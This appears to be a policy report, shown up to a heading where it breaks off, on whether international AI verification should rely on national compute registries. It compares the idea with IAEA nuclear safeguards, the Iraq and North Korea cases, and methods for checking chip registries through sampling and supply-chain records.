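# Whether AI Verification Should Rest on National Accounting

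## What does it mean for AI verification to rest on national accounting?

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Researchers have proposed several agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, arguing that such systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain or could escape human control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same, since a state that held back alone could be left at a disadvantage.

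The proposals rely largely on controlling computing power, or compute. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data. They do this on AI chips, processors designed for that kind of arithmetic, which they house by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity and cooling to run them. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) explains that compute attracts regulators because it is the only physical input among the three main ones, the others being data and algorithms. Unlike an algorithm, which anyone can copy onto a drive, a chip has to be kept somewhere. Chips can also be counted, and a handful of firms make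 them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which excludes the graphics cards in ordinary computers, although the best of those come close to AI chips in capability.

AI verification requires someone to keep count, and the usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that scholars and public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have proposed it as a model, and that in some versions a new agency would monitor advanced chips as the IAEA monitors uranium. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the IAEA's methods as a model for AI, including how it tracks material from production through storage and use. *Hardware-Level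 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on them too, but warns that every such analogy has significant limits. In nuclear safeguards, the inspected state does the counting first and the IAEA checks its figures. An AI agreement could have inspectors without relying on states to do the initial counting.

### The safeguards pattern

In its simplest form, the pattern has three parties. The operator of a reactor or fuel plant records the material that comes in, goes out or gets lost. A state authority sets the rules for those records, compiles them and reports the totals to the IAEA, whose inspectors verify the reports. The IAEA's model text for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), requires each state to establish and maintain a state system of accounting and control (SSAC), meaning the national authority and the procedures that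 track nuclear material. Even a state with almost no nuclear material must have a working SSAC, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016).

The bookkeeping resembles that of a warehouse. For each plant, or each part of a plant with measured entrances and exits, the state reports a balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock as physically counted

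Suppose a data centre kept such a balance for chips. It starts the year with 10,000, receives 2,000 and ships out 600, so its books show 11,400. If a physical count finds 11,380, the operator must explain the missing 20. Chips would in one respect be easier to account for than much nuclear material, because they can be counted as whole items, while weighing a powder involves a measurement error that someone has to estimate.

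The state sends the IAEA an initial report of everything it must place under safeguards, then reports each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. Under the same IAEA text, inspectors on routine visits may check these reports against the underlying records and measure the material independently. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors count fuel assemblies, rods or containers, measure some of their properties, and compare the results with the state's declared figures and the operator's records. The IAEA builds its own inventory for each state from the state's reports and updates it with later reports and inspection results. Under the model text, it must also make "full use" of the state's system and avoid duplicating the state's work unnecessarily.

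### Declarations, accounts and findings

A state can supply a verification regime with a declaration, an accounting system, or findings. A declaration is a statement of what the state holds or does, no matter who compiled it. An accounting system consists of the authority behind the declaration, its rules, the records operators must keep, and the procedures for taking stock. Findings are conclusions the state authority reaches through its own checks, for instance that its officials visited a plant and nothing was missing.

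Outsiders can test the claims in a declaration, follow the records in an accounting system, and do less checking themselves when they rely on a state's findings. The IAEA's mid-1970s article *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material* shows how far reliance on findings could go. Most state authorities at the time only checked that operators were able to account for their material, but some continuously verified that operators had done so. Where a state met this higher standard in coordination with the IAEA's own checks, the IAEA's Board accepted that the agency could raise the minimum amount of missing material it had to be able to detect. The agency would also verify the physical stock less often than the state did.

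In national accounting, a state authority compiles the record of what the state holds, and outsiders check that record. AI verification *rests on* national accounting if the outsiders' conclusions would fail without the accounting system or without its findings. Needing a declaration from the state is not enough. One way to apply the definition is to imagine that the people cheating run the national authority. If the outsiders could still reach their conclusion from their own observations, using the declaration only as a claim to test, then verification does not rest on national accounting.

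By this definition the basic nuclear system does rest on national accounting. The 1970s IAEA article states that the agency alone is responsible for detecting diversion and that this responsibility "cannot be transferred". Yet the IAEA's technical conclusion for each plant is a figure for material unaccounted for, which the agency cannot calculate without a record of what came in and what left. According to the same article, a group of experts who met in Tokyo in 1973 thought each state's system was meant to guard against diversion "by operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction", a list that does not include the government itself. An international body that relies on a state system is therefore relying on a safeguard that was not designed to catch the government, the party it most needs to check. This is the main reason to hesitate before building an AI agreement the same way.

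Other designs use declarations without trusting any national authority. In the scheme of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the operator of a data centre declares the computations it has run, while the verifying side records all data traffic in and out as short, time-stamped digital fingerprints. On request, the operator must show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. The scheme covers only the data centre under observation, not chips the state may be hiding elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten, who focus on detection and do not consider sovereignty, also expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations that states make on joining an agreement. The dispute over national accounting is therefore mostly about who compiles the record and how much of it outsiders must take on trust, rather than whether states should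 declare what they have.

### Three candidates

A verified national compute registry would apply the nuclear pattern to AI. The registry would be a government-run record of how many AI chips there are, who owns them, where they are and when they move. Companies would report to the national authority, the authority would report abroad, and outsiders would check the record against a sample of real chips. The registry would not show what the chips are computing, so an agreement that restricted the training of new models would also need checks on use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a proposal by Scher and colleagues for checks to confirm that declared chips are doing permitted work, such as running existing models, and no large-scale training.

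Under direct monitoring, an international body or another state observes sites and equipment itself. It might station inspectors in data centres, install cameras or study satellite images. Some of the tools may come from trade enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assesses ways for the United States to check where exported chips have ended up, including video inspection of data centres, and suggests that the same methods could later help verify compliance with an AI agreement.

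The remaining candidate is the hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function in an AI chip or an attached device that reports or limits how the chip is used. Baker and colleagues consider security features inside the chip, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. Data from these devices could in principle reach the verifying side without passing through a government office.

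Most authors would combine the three. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found a register of chip locations in seven, on-site inspectors in seven, and verification mechanisms on or off the chip in four. Their tally does not separate registers kept by each government from those kept by an international body, which is the distinction that matters for national accounting. Parties that combine the three would still need to know which to believe if a registry, an inspector and a sensor disagreed.

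### Direct and indirect verification

Harack and colleagues draw a related distinction between direct and indirect verification. Verification is direct when another state or an international institution itself examines a state's behaviour in detail. It is indirect when the outside body assesses compliance through the work of an intermediate regulator, usually a domestic one. Under one indirect design, an international organisation would judge how fully each state has written agreed AI standards into its own law, much as happens in civil aviation, shipping and finance. Under another, states would send groups of experts to review one another, as they already do through the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering.

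Harack and colleagues think the state doing the checking will probably prefer direct verification, because the information is more reliable. The state under inspection will probably prefer indirect verification, which lets it put barriers around its most valuable secrets. Most of their report assumes direct verification, but they ask readers not to treat this as a position on the political question of which kind to use.

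Verification that uses a national registry could be indirect or direct. If the outside body only audits the regulator, by reading its rules and testing its procedures, the verification is indirect. If the body's inspectors also visit data centres and count chips against the register, each count is a direct observation, even though the state supplied the list. Nuclear safeguards combine the two. The more counting outside inspectors do, the less they depend on the state's findings, but they still need its records to know what should be there.

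### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it had to. If a government registers 50,000 chips at five data centres and inspectors find all of them there, the declaration is correct. If the government keeps another 20,000 in a building it never mentioned, the declaration is incomplete, and those 20,000 chips are undeclared capacity.

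An inspector can test correctness by checking the items on the list, but testing completeness requires looking for items missing from it. Good accounts help with part of that search because they can reveal that a chip was recorded and later disappeared. They help much less with chips that were never recorded, unless another record, such as a manufacturer's sales ledger, shows that they exist.

Nuclear inspectors now check both properties. For states that apply an additional agreement giving inspectors wider access, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion", which covers the absence of undeclared material as well as the proper use of declared material. It did so for 74 countries at the end of 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). The legal basis for verifying completeness has been contested. Arms Control Law's *A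 Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) rejects the view that the basic agreement had always allowed the IAEA to do this, and treats that view as a break with what states and officials understood before the first Gulf War.

The framework of Baker and colleagues shows that a state's declaration of its AI activity could be incomplete in two ways. The state might hide whole data centres, or it might declare a data centre but leave out some of the work done there. A registry can help with hidden data centres because it records hardware, but it does little about hidden work at a known site.

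### Four tests

This report compares the candidates on four tests. The first is whether an arrangement would catch a cheating government, which is harder than catching a company that cheats without its government's knowledge. The second is how much money, staff and equipment the arrangement would require, and the third is how soon it could work. The fourth is sovereignty, meaning how much control a state would give up over its territory, machines and secrets. Arrangements that do better on the first test often do worse on the fourth, because the access that reassures a rival can also expose military or commercial information. Inspectors in other fields reduce this conflict through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the check.

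The remaining test is whether states would accept such a system, and the United States and China matter most. The nuclear precedent offers limited guidance here. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The United States and China are two of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, so that duty has never applied to them.

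## Why did nuclear safeguards use national accounts, and did they catch cheating states?

### The dispute of 1946

Governments settled on national accounts for nuclear material in 1970, more than twenty years after they had failed to agree on a much more intrusive plan. That plan came from five consultants whom the American government asked in January 1946 how the world might control atomic energy. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson of the State Department, who led the committee they advised, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who chaired their group. The consultants set out to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not give security while governments ran their own nuclear plants.

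Their reasoning began with the overlap between peaceful and military work. Enriching uranium means raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily, and a plant that does this for power stations can also do it for bombs. If every nation owns such plants and promises not to misuse them, its neighbours can rely only on that promise and on what inspectors find. Suspicion then gives each state a motive to start a secret programme. AI chips raise the same problem, because a data centre that runs a permitted model can later train a forbidden one.

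The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the work. Inspectors would need to know the technology as well as the operators did, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant (a type of enrichment factory) would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts. Barnard and colleagues thought that few able scientists would want such a job and that the host country would resent foreigners prying into its industry.

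They proposed instead that an international authority should own and run the dangerous activities, leaving research and safer uses in national or private hands. Inspection would still be vital, but simpler. If no state had a legitimate reason to run an enrichment plant, inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Five days later the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons that each state would enforce through its own criminal law. Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation, calls this arrangement "the very opposite of international inspection" in *A forerunner of the NPT?*.

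In June 1947 the Soviet Union went further, proposing that states keep their own mines and plants while an international commission periodically sent inspectors to verify the accounts, weigh and measure the stocks, and investigate any suspected violation. The Soviet delegate ruled out continuous inspection, which he said would turn into management. The Western majority rejected the plan in April 1948 by nine votes to two. Experts from four delegations, including Goldschmidt, had argued that it would not prevent diversion, had no effective means of finding secret activity, and did not provide for prompt enforcement. They also objected that its timetable would have required the United States to give up its bombs before any international control began.

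In 1986, Goldschmidt wrote that the same objections would have blocked the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose safeguards closely resemble the Soviet plan he had helped to defeat. The Soviet plan was stricter in one respect, because it covered uranium mines, which the treaty's inspectors did not visit. He still believed that international management would have given better protection than periodic inspection, but he regretted that the West had held out for it and refused even to negotiate over the inspection plan, which states might have accepted.

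### The bargain of 1970

In the early years of the IAEA, founded in 1957, a country that sold a reactor or fuel would often require the buyer to accept IAEA inspection of that item. The NPT, in force from March 1970, extended safeguards to all the nuclear material that states without nuclear weapons held for peaceful use. That April, the IAEA's Board set up a Safeguards Committee to work out what the new safeguards agreements should contain. The committee met 82 times and produced the model text known as INFCIRC/153.

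Two of its paragraphs define the role of national accounts. Paragraph 7 gives the IAEA the right to verify the "findings of the State's system" through independent measurements and observations. Paragraph 31, which contains the "full use" rule, discourages inspectors from repeating too much of the state's work. Paragraph 81 links the two by making the amount of routine inspection depend partly on the quality of the state's system. Signs of quality include whether the accounting system is independent of the plant operators, how promptly the state reports, and how well its figures agree with the IAEA's.

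The text also caps inspection. The yearly allowance for a reactor is one-sixth of a person-year, or 50 days of one inspector's time. For a plant that handles more than five kilograms of plutonium, the allowance is

maximum inspection days per year = 30 × √E

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput of plutonium in kilograms, whichever is larger. The allowance never falls below 450 days. A plant handling 400 kilograms could thus receive up to 600 days, the full-time work of two inspectors. A plant with four times as much plutonium would get only twice the inspection. These are very different numbers from the 300 inspectors whom the consultants of 1946 had thought necessary at one enrichment plant.

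Cost was one reason for the change. The old system followed even small quantities of material indefinitely. *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) warned that simply extending this system as the nuclear industry grew over the next twenty years could become extremely expensive and would probably be inefficient. Ungerer, who represented West Germany in Vienna, explains in *Safeguards* (1971) that a national system standing between the plant operators and the IAEA reduces the agency's costs, because the agency then only has to verify the system's findings.

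Ungerer also stresses equal treatment. Members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, already had a regional inspectorate, and other industrial states did not want the IAEA to burden them more heavily than Euratom members. Japan proposed that inspection everywhere should consist of verifying the safeguards system of a state or group of states, and the Australian paper recommended supporting the proposal. The industrial states had leverage because several of them had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they had an acceptable safeguards agreement.

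States also worried about commercial secrets. Under the IAEA's model text, inspectors on routine visits have access only to the accounting and operating records and to "strategic points", which the state and the agency agree on in advance. A state can have inspectors read sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of sending them abroad. It can also ask for a separate accounting boundary around a secret industrial process, so that the agency measures what enters and leaves without watching what happens inside. The state may also reject individual inspectors. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, argued that safeguards should not become "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". He thought their purpose was to restrain states from considering diversion, not to catch them in the act.

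States had their own use for the accounts, since a government wants to know if an employee is stealing plutonium. In its 2016 guidance, the IAEA still tells governments that cooperating effectively on safeguards strengthens nuclear security and lowers the risk of unauthorised use. If a state needs the accounts anyway, it makes sense for inspectors to start from them.

These were good reasons for using national accounts, but only the concern about theft has much to do with detection, and that means detecting thieves rather than governments. For a suspected government, the negotiators relied mainly on the special inspection, an extra visit that the IAEA could seek if the state's information was inadequate. Even then, the agency normally needed the state's agreement to go beyond the usual locations. If the state refused, the agency's Board could demand urgent action and, if it still did not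 comply, take the matter to the UN Security Council.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers under a Security Council resolution uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that the earlier visits had missed. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the United States Congress, reports that this massive programme ran in parallel with the declared activities and was partly located near them.

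This could happen partly because the rules of 1970 limited inspectors on routine visits to examining records and measuring material at agreed points. They had no right to enter a neighbouring building that Iraq had not declared. Checks on the declared material gave no warning that the declaration was incomplete, and measuring the declared fuel more often would not have given inspectors access to that building. A more competent national authority would not have helped either, because it would have answered to the same government that was running the weapons programme.

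Iraq was the most serious case but not the only one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that safeguards under the basic agreements repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, but that each programme was discovered or abandoned before the state had a weapon, though Iraq came close. This is only partly reassuring, because Iraq's programme was discovered only after a war.

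Defenders of the system reply that it was designed to watch declared material and did so. The Office of Technology Assessment partly supports them. It explains that before the war, member states had implicitly asked the IAEA to make sure that known facilities were not serving weapons programmes, but had given it neither the political backing nor the money to look for hidden ones. It also found that safeguards make it much harder for a state to misuse a declared facility undetected. Iraq's decision to build a separate programme fits that finding, although Iraq may simply have needed more material than its declared sites could provide.

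The defence is weaker for large plants that handle material in bulk. The same study found that the IAEA's accounting methods could not assure detection if a bomb's worth of plutonium went missing each year from a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, once the plant handled around 100 tons of fuel a year. Used fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a plant of that size handles roughly one ton of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent measurement error would be about 10 kilograms, while the IAEA put the amount needed for a bomb at up to 8. Cameras, seals and checks on the plant's design make diversion harder, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought their contribution very difficult to quantify.

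A clean record would not prove that no diversion had occurred, because undetected diversions would not appear in it. Counting chips would avoid the measurement problem, but a state could still leave chips off its list, as Iraq did with the equipment it hid.

### North Korea, 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. In its first declaration, the government reported about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 per cent of the amount needed for a bomb. It said its technicians had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

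IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, including smears from equipment and specimens of plutonium and waste. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The results pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation.

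The declaration was therefore false, but the samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites, which American satellite photographs had helped to identify. The inspection might have settled the question, but North Korea refused it and announced in March that it would leave the NPT.

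In North Korea, inspectors tested whether the declaration was correct and found evidence that it was incomplete. The history of the plutonium they were shown differed from the declared one, so there had probably been more of it. The declaration was useful because it committed the government to a specific quantity and date, which laboratory analysis could contradict. The finding would have been the same even if every official in the North Korean accounting authority had been lying, so by the definition used here it did not rest on national accounting.

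The finding depended on access, because inspectors could take smears at Yongbyon after North Korea had declared the plant and let them in, but would have had nothing to test at a site they did not know about. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the IAEA sampled facilities the United States would almost certainly not have been able to visit, which is an argument for giving the work to an international body. The finding also depended on the chemistry of plutonium, which preserves some evidence of its history. Counting chips would not reveal what they had been used for two years earlier, so an AI agreement would need some other evidence of past use.

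Detection also failed to restore compliance. The IAEA cannot force its way into a site, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that only the Security Council can make binding demands on a state that refuses. The safeguards exposed North Korea's false declaration but did not establish how much plutonium it had.

### The Additional Protocol and other repairs

The two cases led to a long revision of safeguards. Its main legal result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, the text for a further agreement that a state can conclude on top of its basic one. The basic agreement is mostly about nuclear material. Under the protocol, the IAEA's guidance explains, a state also reports on:

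- fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material
- uranium mines and concentration plants
- plans for developing its nuclear industry
- exports and imports of specified equipment

Safeguards thus extended to mines, which the Soviet proposal of 1947 had also covered. Inspectors also gained "complementary access" to more places, including buildings on a nuclear site that contain no declared material. They usually have to give 24 hours' notice.

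Much of the new information under the protocol still comes from the state, but inspectors have more statements to compare with one another and with evidence from elsewhere. A state that secretly imports equipment, for example, may be exposed by what the exporting country reports. To hide a plant, it may have to falsify its trade and research declarations consistently and persuade a supplier to do the same.

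The IAEA also made environmental sampling a regular tool, extending the approach that worked in North Korea. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, where microscopic particles can show, for instance, that someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Inspectors can only take samples where they have access, so the wider access under the protocol makes sampling more useful.

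The IAEA relies heavily on others to find places worth visiting. Baker describes how inspectors combine their own limited information with voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies. The Office of Technology Assessment had already warned that the IAEA is not an intelligence organisation, and that its chance of finding hidden activity would depend on what member states chose to share and how well it could judge that information. Inspectors therefore rely less on the suspected government but more on its rivals, who may withhold information or have reasons to exaggerate.

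The IAEA has also changed how it plans inspections. Under the "State-level concept", which Cooley and Moran explain in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Analysts map the routes by which the country could obtain material for a weapon, estimate how long each step would take, and decide which routes to watch most closely. If a country could build centrifuges to enrich uranium, inspectors might concentrate on signs that it was making or importing uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. If the IAEA has already concluded that a country has no undeclared material, it might give less priority to used fuel at power reactors, so its assessment of undeclared material affects how closely inspectors check declared material.

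Baker knows of no major failure of this stronger system where both the basic agreement and the protocol apply. This record is encouraging, but it rests on few known attempts to cheat and cannot include violations that nobody has found. States also choose whether to adopt the protocol, which limits what the record can prove, because a government with something to hide has an obvious reason to stay with the weaker agreement. Iran and Syria, for example, had no protocol in force when they began building undeclared facilities.

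### Do safeguards still rest on national accounts?

Safeguards on declared material still rely on national accounts. The IAEA needs the state's records, and it considers the quality of the national system when it decides how much to verify. It also helps states improve their systems. Between 2004 and 2021, teams of IAEA staff and outside experts carried out 24 voluntary reviews of national systems in 23 countries (IAEA 2021).

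The IAEA is much more cautious about the state's own findings. Cooley and Moran write that the national authority is usually part of the government, so the IAEA must assume it would be complicit in any diversion by the state. They describe how the agency has saved effort by checking random samples, sharing equipment that it can authenticate and calibrate itself, and conducting some inspections jointly with Euratom while drawing its own conclusions. But more than forty years after the model text called for "full use" of the state's system, the agency had not worked out how to use a national authority's inspection records to save effort without losing effectiveness.

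When inspectors look for undeclared material, they rely less on national accounts and draw on wider access, samples, trade reports and intelligence, treating the state's declaration as one set of claims among others. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1995 that ruling out hidden facilities probably mattered more than small improvements in safeguards at declared ones, but that diversion from declared sites would become attractive again if safeguards there decayed. On that view, national accounts are worth keeping because they block the easiest way to cheat. A government that wants a weapon then has to build a second set of facilities in secret, which costs more and gives outsiders more to find.

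The history can also support starting an AI agreement with an imperfect registry. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends that states start with an incomplete system for AI whose gaps they can close quickly when the political will exists. But in the nuclear case, twenty-seven years passed between the start of the Safeguards Committee's work and the Additional Protocol, and it took Iraq's near success to persuade governments to act. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the most basic limit on better detection was how much more sovereignty states would give up. States that begin with national accounts would therefore do well to agree at the outset on what further access inspectors will get and when, because a government that is already hiding something will have little reason to grant it later.

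## What can outsiders learn by checking a national compute registry?

Outsiders who check a national compute registry can learn whether the listed chips exist and are where the state says they are. If they can also see the records of the companies that make and sell chips, they may find chips that the state left out. They cannot learn from either source what the chips are being used for.

### What the registry would record

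Published proposals overlap enough to show what a typical registry entry would contain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data-centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers also report each transfer, so that more than one company would have to lie to hide a sale.

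| Field | What the operator enters | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Maker, model and serial number | Read the number on the chip and test that the chip works |
| Owner | The company or agency, and whoever controls it | Compare with contracts and company filings |
| Site | Building and rack | Visit, or watch by video |
| Transfers | Date, sender and receiver | Compare with the other party's entry and customs papers |
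| Retirement | Date, reason and proof of destruction | Watch the destruction |

The identity field matters most because every other entry refers to a particular chip. It is also open to fraud, since anyone can peel off a label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests checking serial numbers first, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

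The owner field shows who bought a chip, which may not be who uses it. Cloud companies rent out computing power by the hour, and a front company can hold chips for somebody else.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require a state to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, states report most changes in their stock of nuclear material after they happen. Advance notice would let inspectors watch the loading, and a government could not invent a shipment afterwards to explain missing chips.

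A state could easily cheat when retiring chips by writing off working ones as scrap and moving them to a secret site. The same draft closes this gap by counting broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty's international body has arranged for someone to certify their destruction.

### Balancing the books

Suppose a state starts the year with 100,000 registered chips, receives 60,000, ships out 10,000 and retires 5,000. Its books should show

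100,000 + 60,000 − 10,000 − 5,000 = 145,000

If a physical count finds 143,800, the state has 1,200 chips to explain, or about 0.8 per cent of the total.

Measurement error could explain a gap of that size in a stock of uranium powder, but not in a stock of chips. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) says that for material that comes in separate items, the expected difference between the recorded and counted stock is normally zero. A shortfall of even a few chips therefore means that someone has made a mistake or chips are gone. The handbook adds that missing material does not in itself show diversion, but the amount missing gives an estimate of how much might have been available to divert.

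The state might have an innocent explanation for the gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. At that rate, a stock of 145,000 would need about 650 replacements a year. If operators took these from registered spares and threw the failed chips away without recording the disposal, that would account for just over half the gap. Inspectors could ask to see the discarded chips, but they would still need an explanation for the other 550.

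Outsiders should also carry unexplained losses forward from year to year. A state that lost 1,200 chips a year would have 4,800 missing after four years. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with as few as 5,000 chips each might eventually be able to carry out a large training run together.

A chip count that matches the registry does not prove that the registered chips are still there, because a state could replace 1,200 advanced chips with slower ones, or with empty casings, without changing the total. Inspectors therefore have to compare the chips' identities as well as the totals. Even if both matched, they would not learn what the chips were used for, because a chip's entry stays the same whatever it computes.

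### Checking a sample

Inspectors are unlikely to examine 145,000 chips one by one. They can draw entries at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the entries are false (1,450 in the example), 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent are false (145 entries), the chance drops to 26 per cent, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95. The same 300 checks would work almost as well on a registry ten times the size with the same share of false entries. Sampling is therefore an efficient way to catch a state that has falsified its registry on a large scale, but a poor way to catch one that has falsified a few entries.

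The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If decoys fooled them nine times out of ten, 300 checks of a list with 1 per cent false entries would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one, the same as if 0.1 per cent were false and inspectors recognised them all. The sample must also cover every site. If a state has 20 data centres and all the false entries are at one of them, inspectors who visit five sites at random have a one-in-four chance of visiting that one, however many chips they check.

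Checks also need to come as a surprise, because a host with enough warning could borrow chips from one site to fill the racks at another. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a way to do this without site visits. The American government would pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, which would leave little time to bring a chip back from another country. Staff would still have to spot replicas and chips with swapped labels. The proposal is for policing American exports. China would presumably object to handing working chips to an American embassy, so a treaty would need a more neutral place to send them.

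### Chips missing from the list

A sample drawn from the registry cannot reveal chips that are missing from it. Inspectors could check all 145,000 entries and find every chip in its place while the state kept another 40,000 somewhere else. A partial remedy, borrowed from accounting, is to pick chips from the racks and look for them in the registry. This exposes unregistered chips at the sites inspectors visit, but not in buildings they don't know about.

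Inspectors can also compare the registry with records that other people keep, as nuclear accounting already does. When a plant receives nuclear material, it reports the sender's figure to the IAEA and then reports any difference from its own measurement. For chips, suppose the registry lists 60,000 arrivals but suppliers' ledgers list 64,000 deliveries to that country. Inspectors would then know of 4,000 chips that they could not have discovered by counting the registered stock.

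*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that inspectors compare registry entries with chip factories' output logs, customs and shipping papers, and the purchase records of large cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that analysts can already use customs data to identify countries used to route chips around export controls, and it describes a chip registry as feasible in the near term.

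Matching works best near the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each new chip from there through testing and packaging to its installation in a data centre. After the factory, however, Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders and a few large distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that following the full paper trail of every chip is infeasible, and rates checks on export documents low in effectiveness, partly because people can forge them.

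If every state kept a registry, inspectors could compare the registries' combined total with world production. The number of chips made should equal the number registered plus the number destroyed. A shortfall would show that chips were missing, but not which country had them. Older chips would be hard to account for, because millions already existed in 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of them.

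The method is also weaker where a state makes its own chips. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories produce, and the Chinese government could order changes to both Huawei's sales ledger and the national registry being checked against it. China would have a similar worry about the United States, because Nvidia is an American company. Chinese inspectors would probably trust the output logs of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, more than Nvidia's sales figures, although they might suspect Taiwan of siding with the United States.

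Outsiders could check a national registry against chip production by putting inspectors in the factories. Scher and Thiergart suggest inventory audits, cameras and interviews with employees. They also think that tracking critical equipment, such as the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, could probably prevent covert chip production for years. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, saying that a secret factory cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the plant would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. The remaining risk would then be that a known factory produces more than it reports. But if inspectors have to monitor production themselves, their conclusion no longer rests on the national registry alone.

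### Who would receive the reports?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. Krawec judged them on technical difficulty, the institutions they would need, political support and time. One of the tools is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a plant. Its equivalent would be a confidential hardware inventory report, in which a company lists the chips, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems at a data centre.

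Krawec rated this idea low in feasibility, while Scher and Thiergart rated a chip registry high and thought it could be ready in less than a year. Scher and Thiergart ask whether the method would work, assuming that governments strongly want an agreement, whereas Krawec asks what could happen under present conditions and sees no international body with the power to make companies report.

Krawec's objection applies most strongly to a registry in which companies report directly to an international body. A national government can already order companies on its territory to report to it, so national registries could exist before any treaty. This is a practical reason to start with them, but it does not make them trustworthy to a rival. Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to comparing states' reports with inspectors' findings and other sources, and a national registry would supply only the reports.

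### What governments record now

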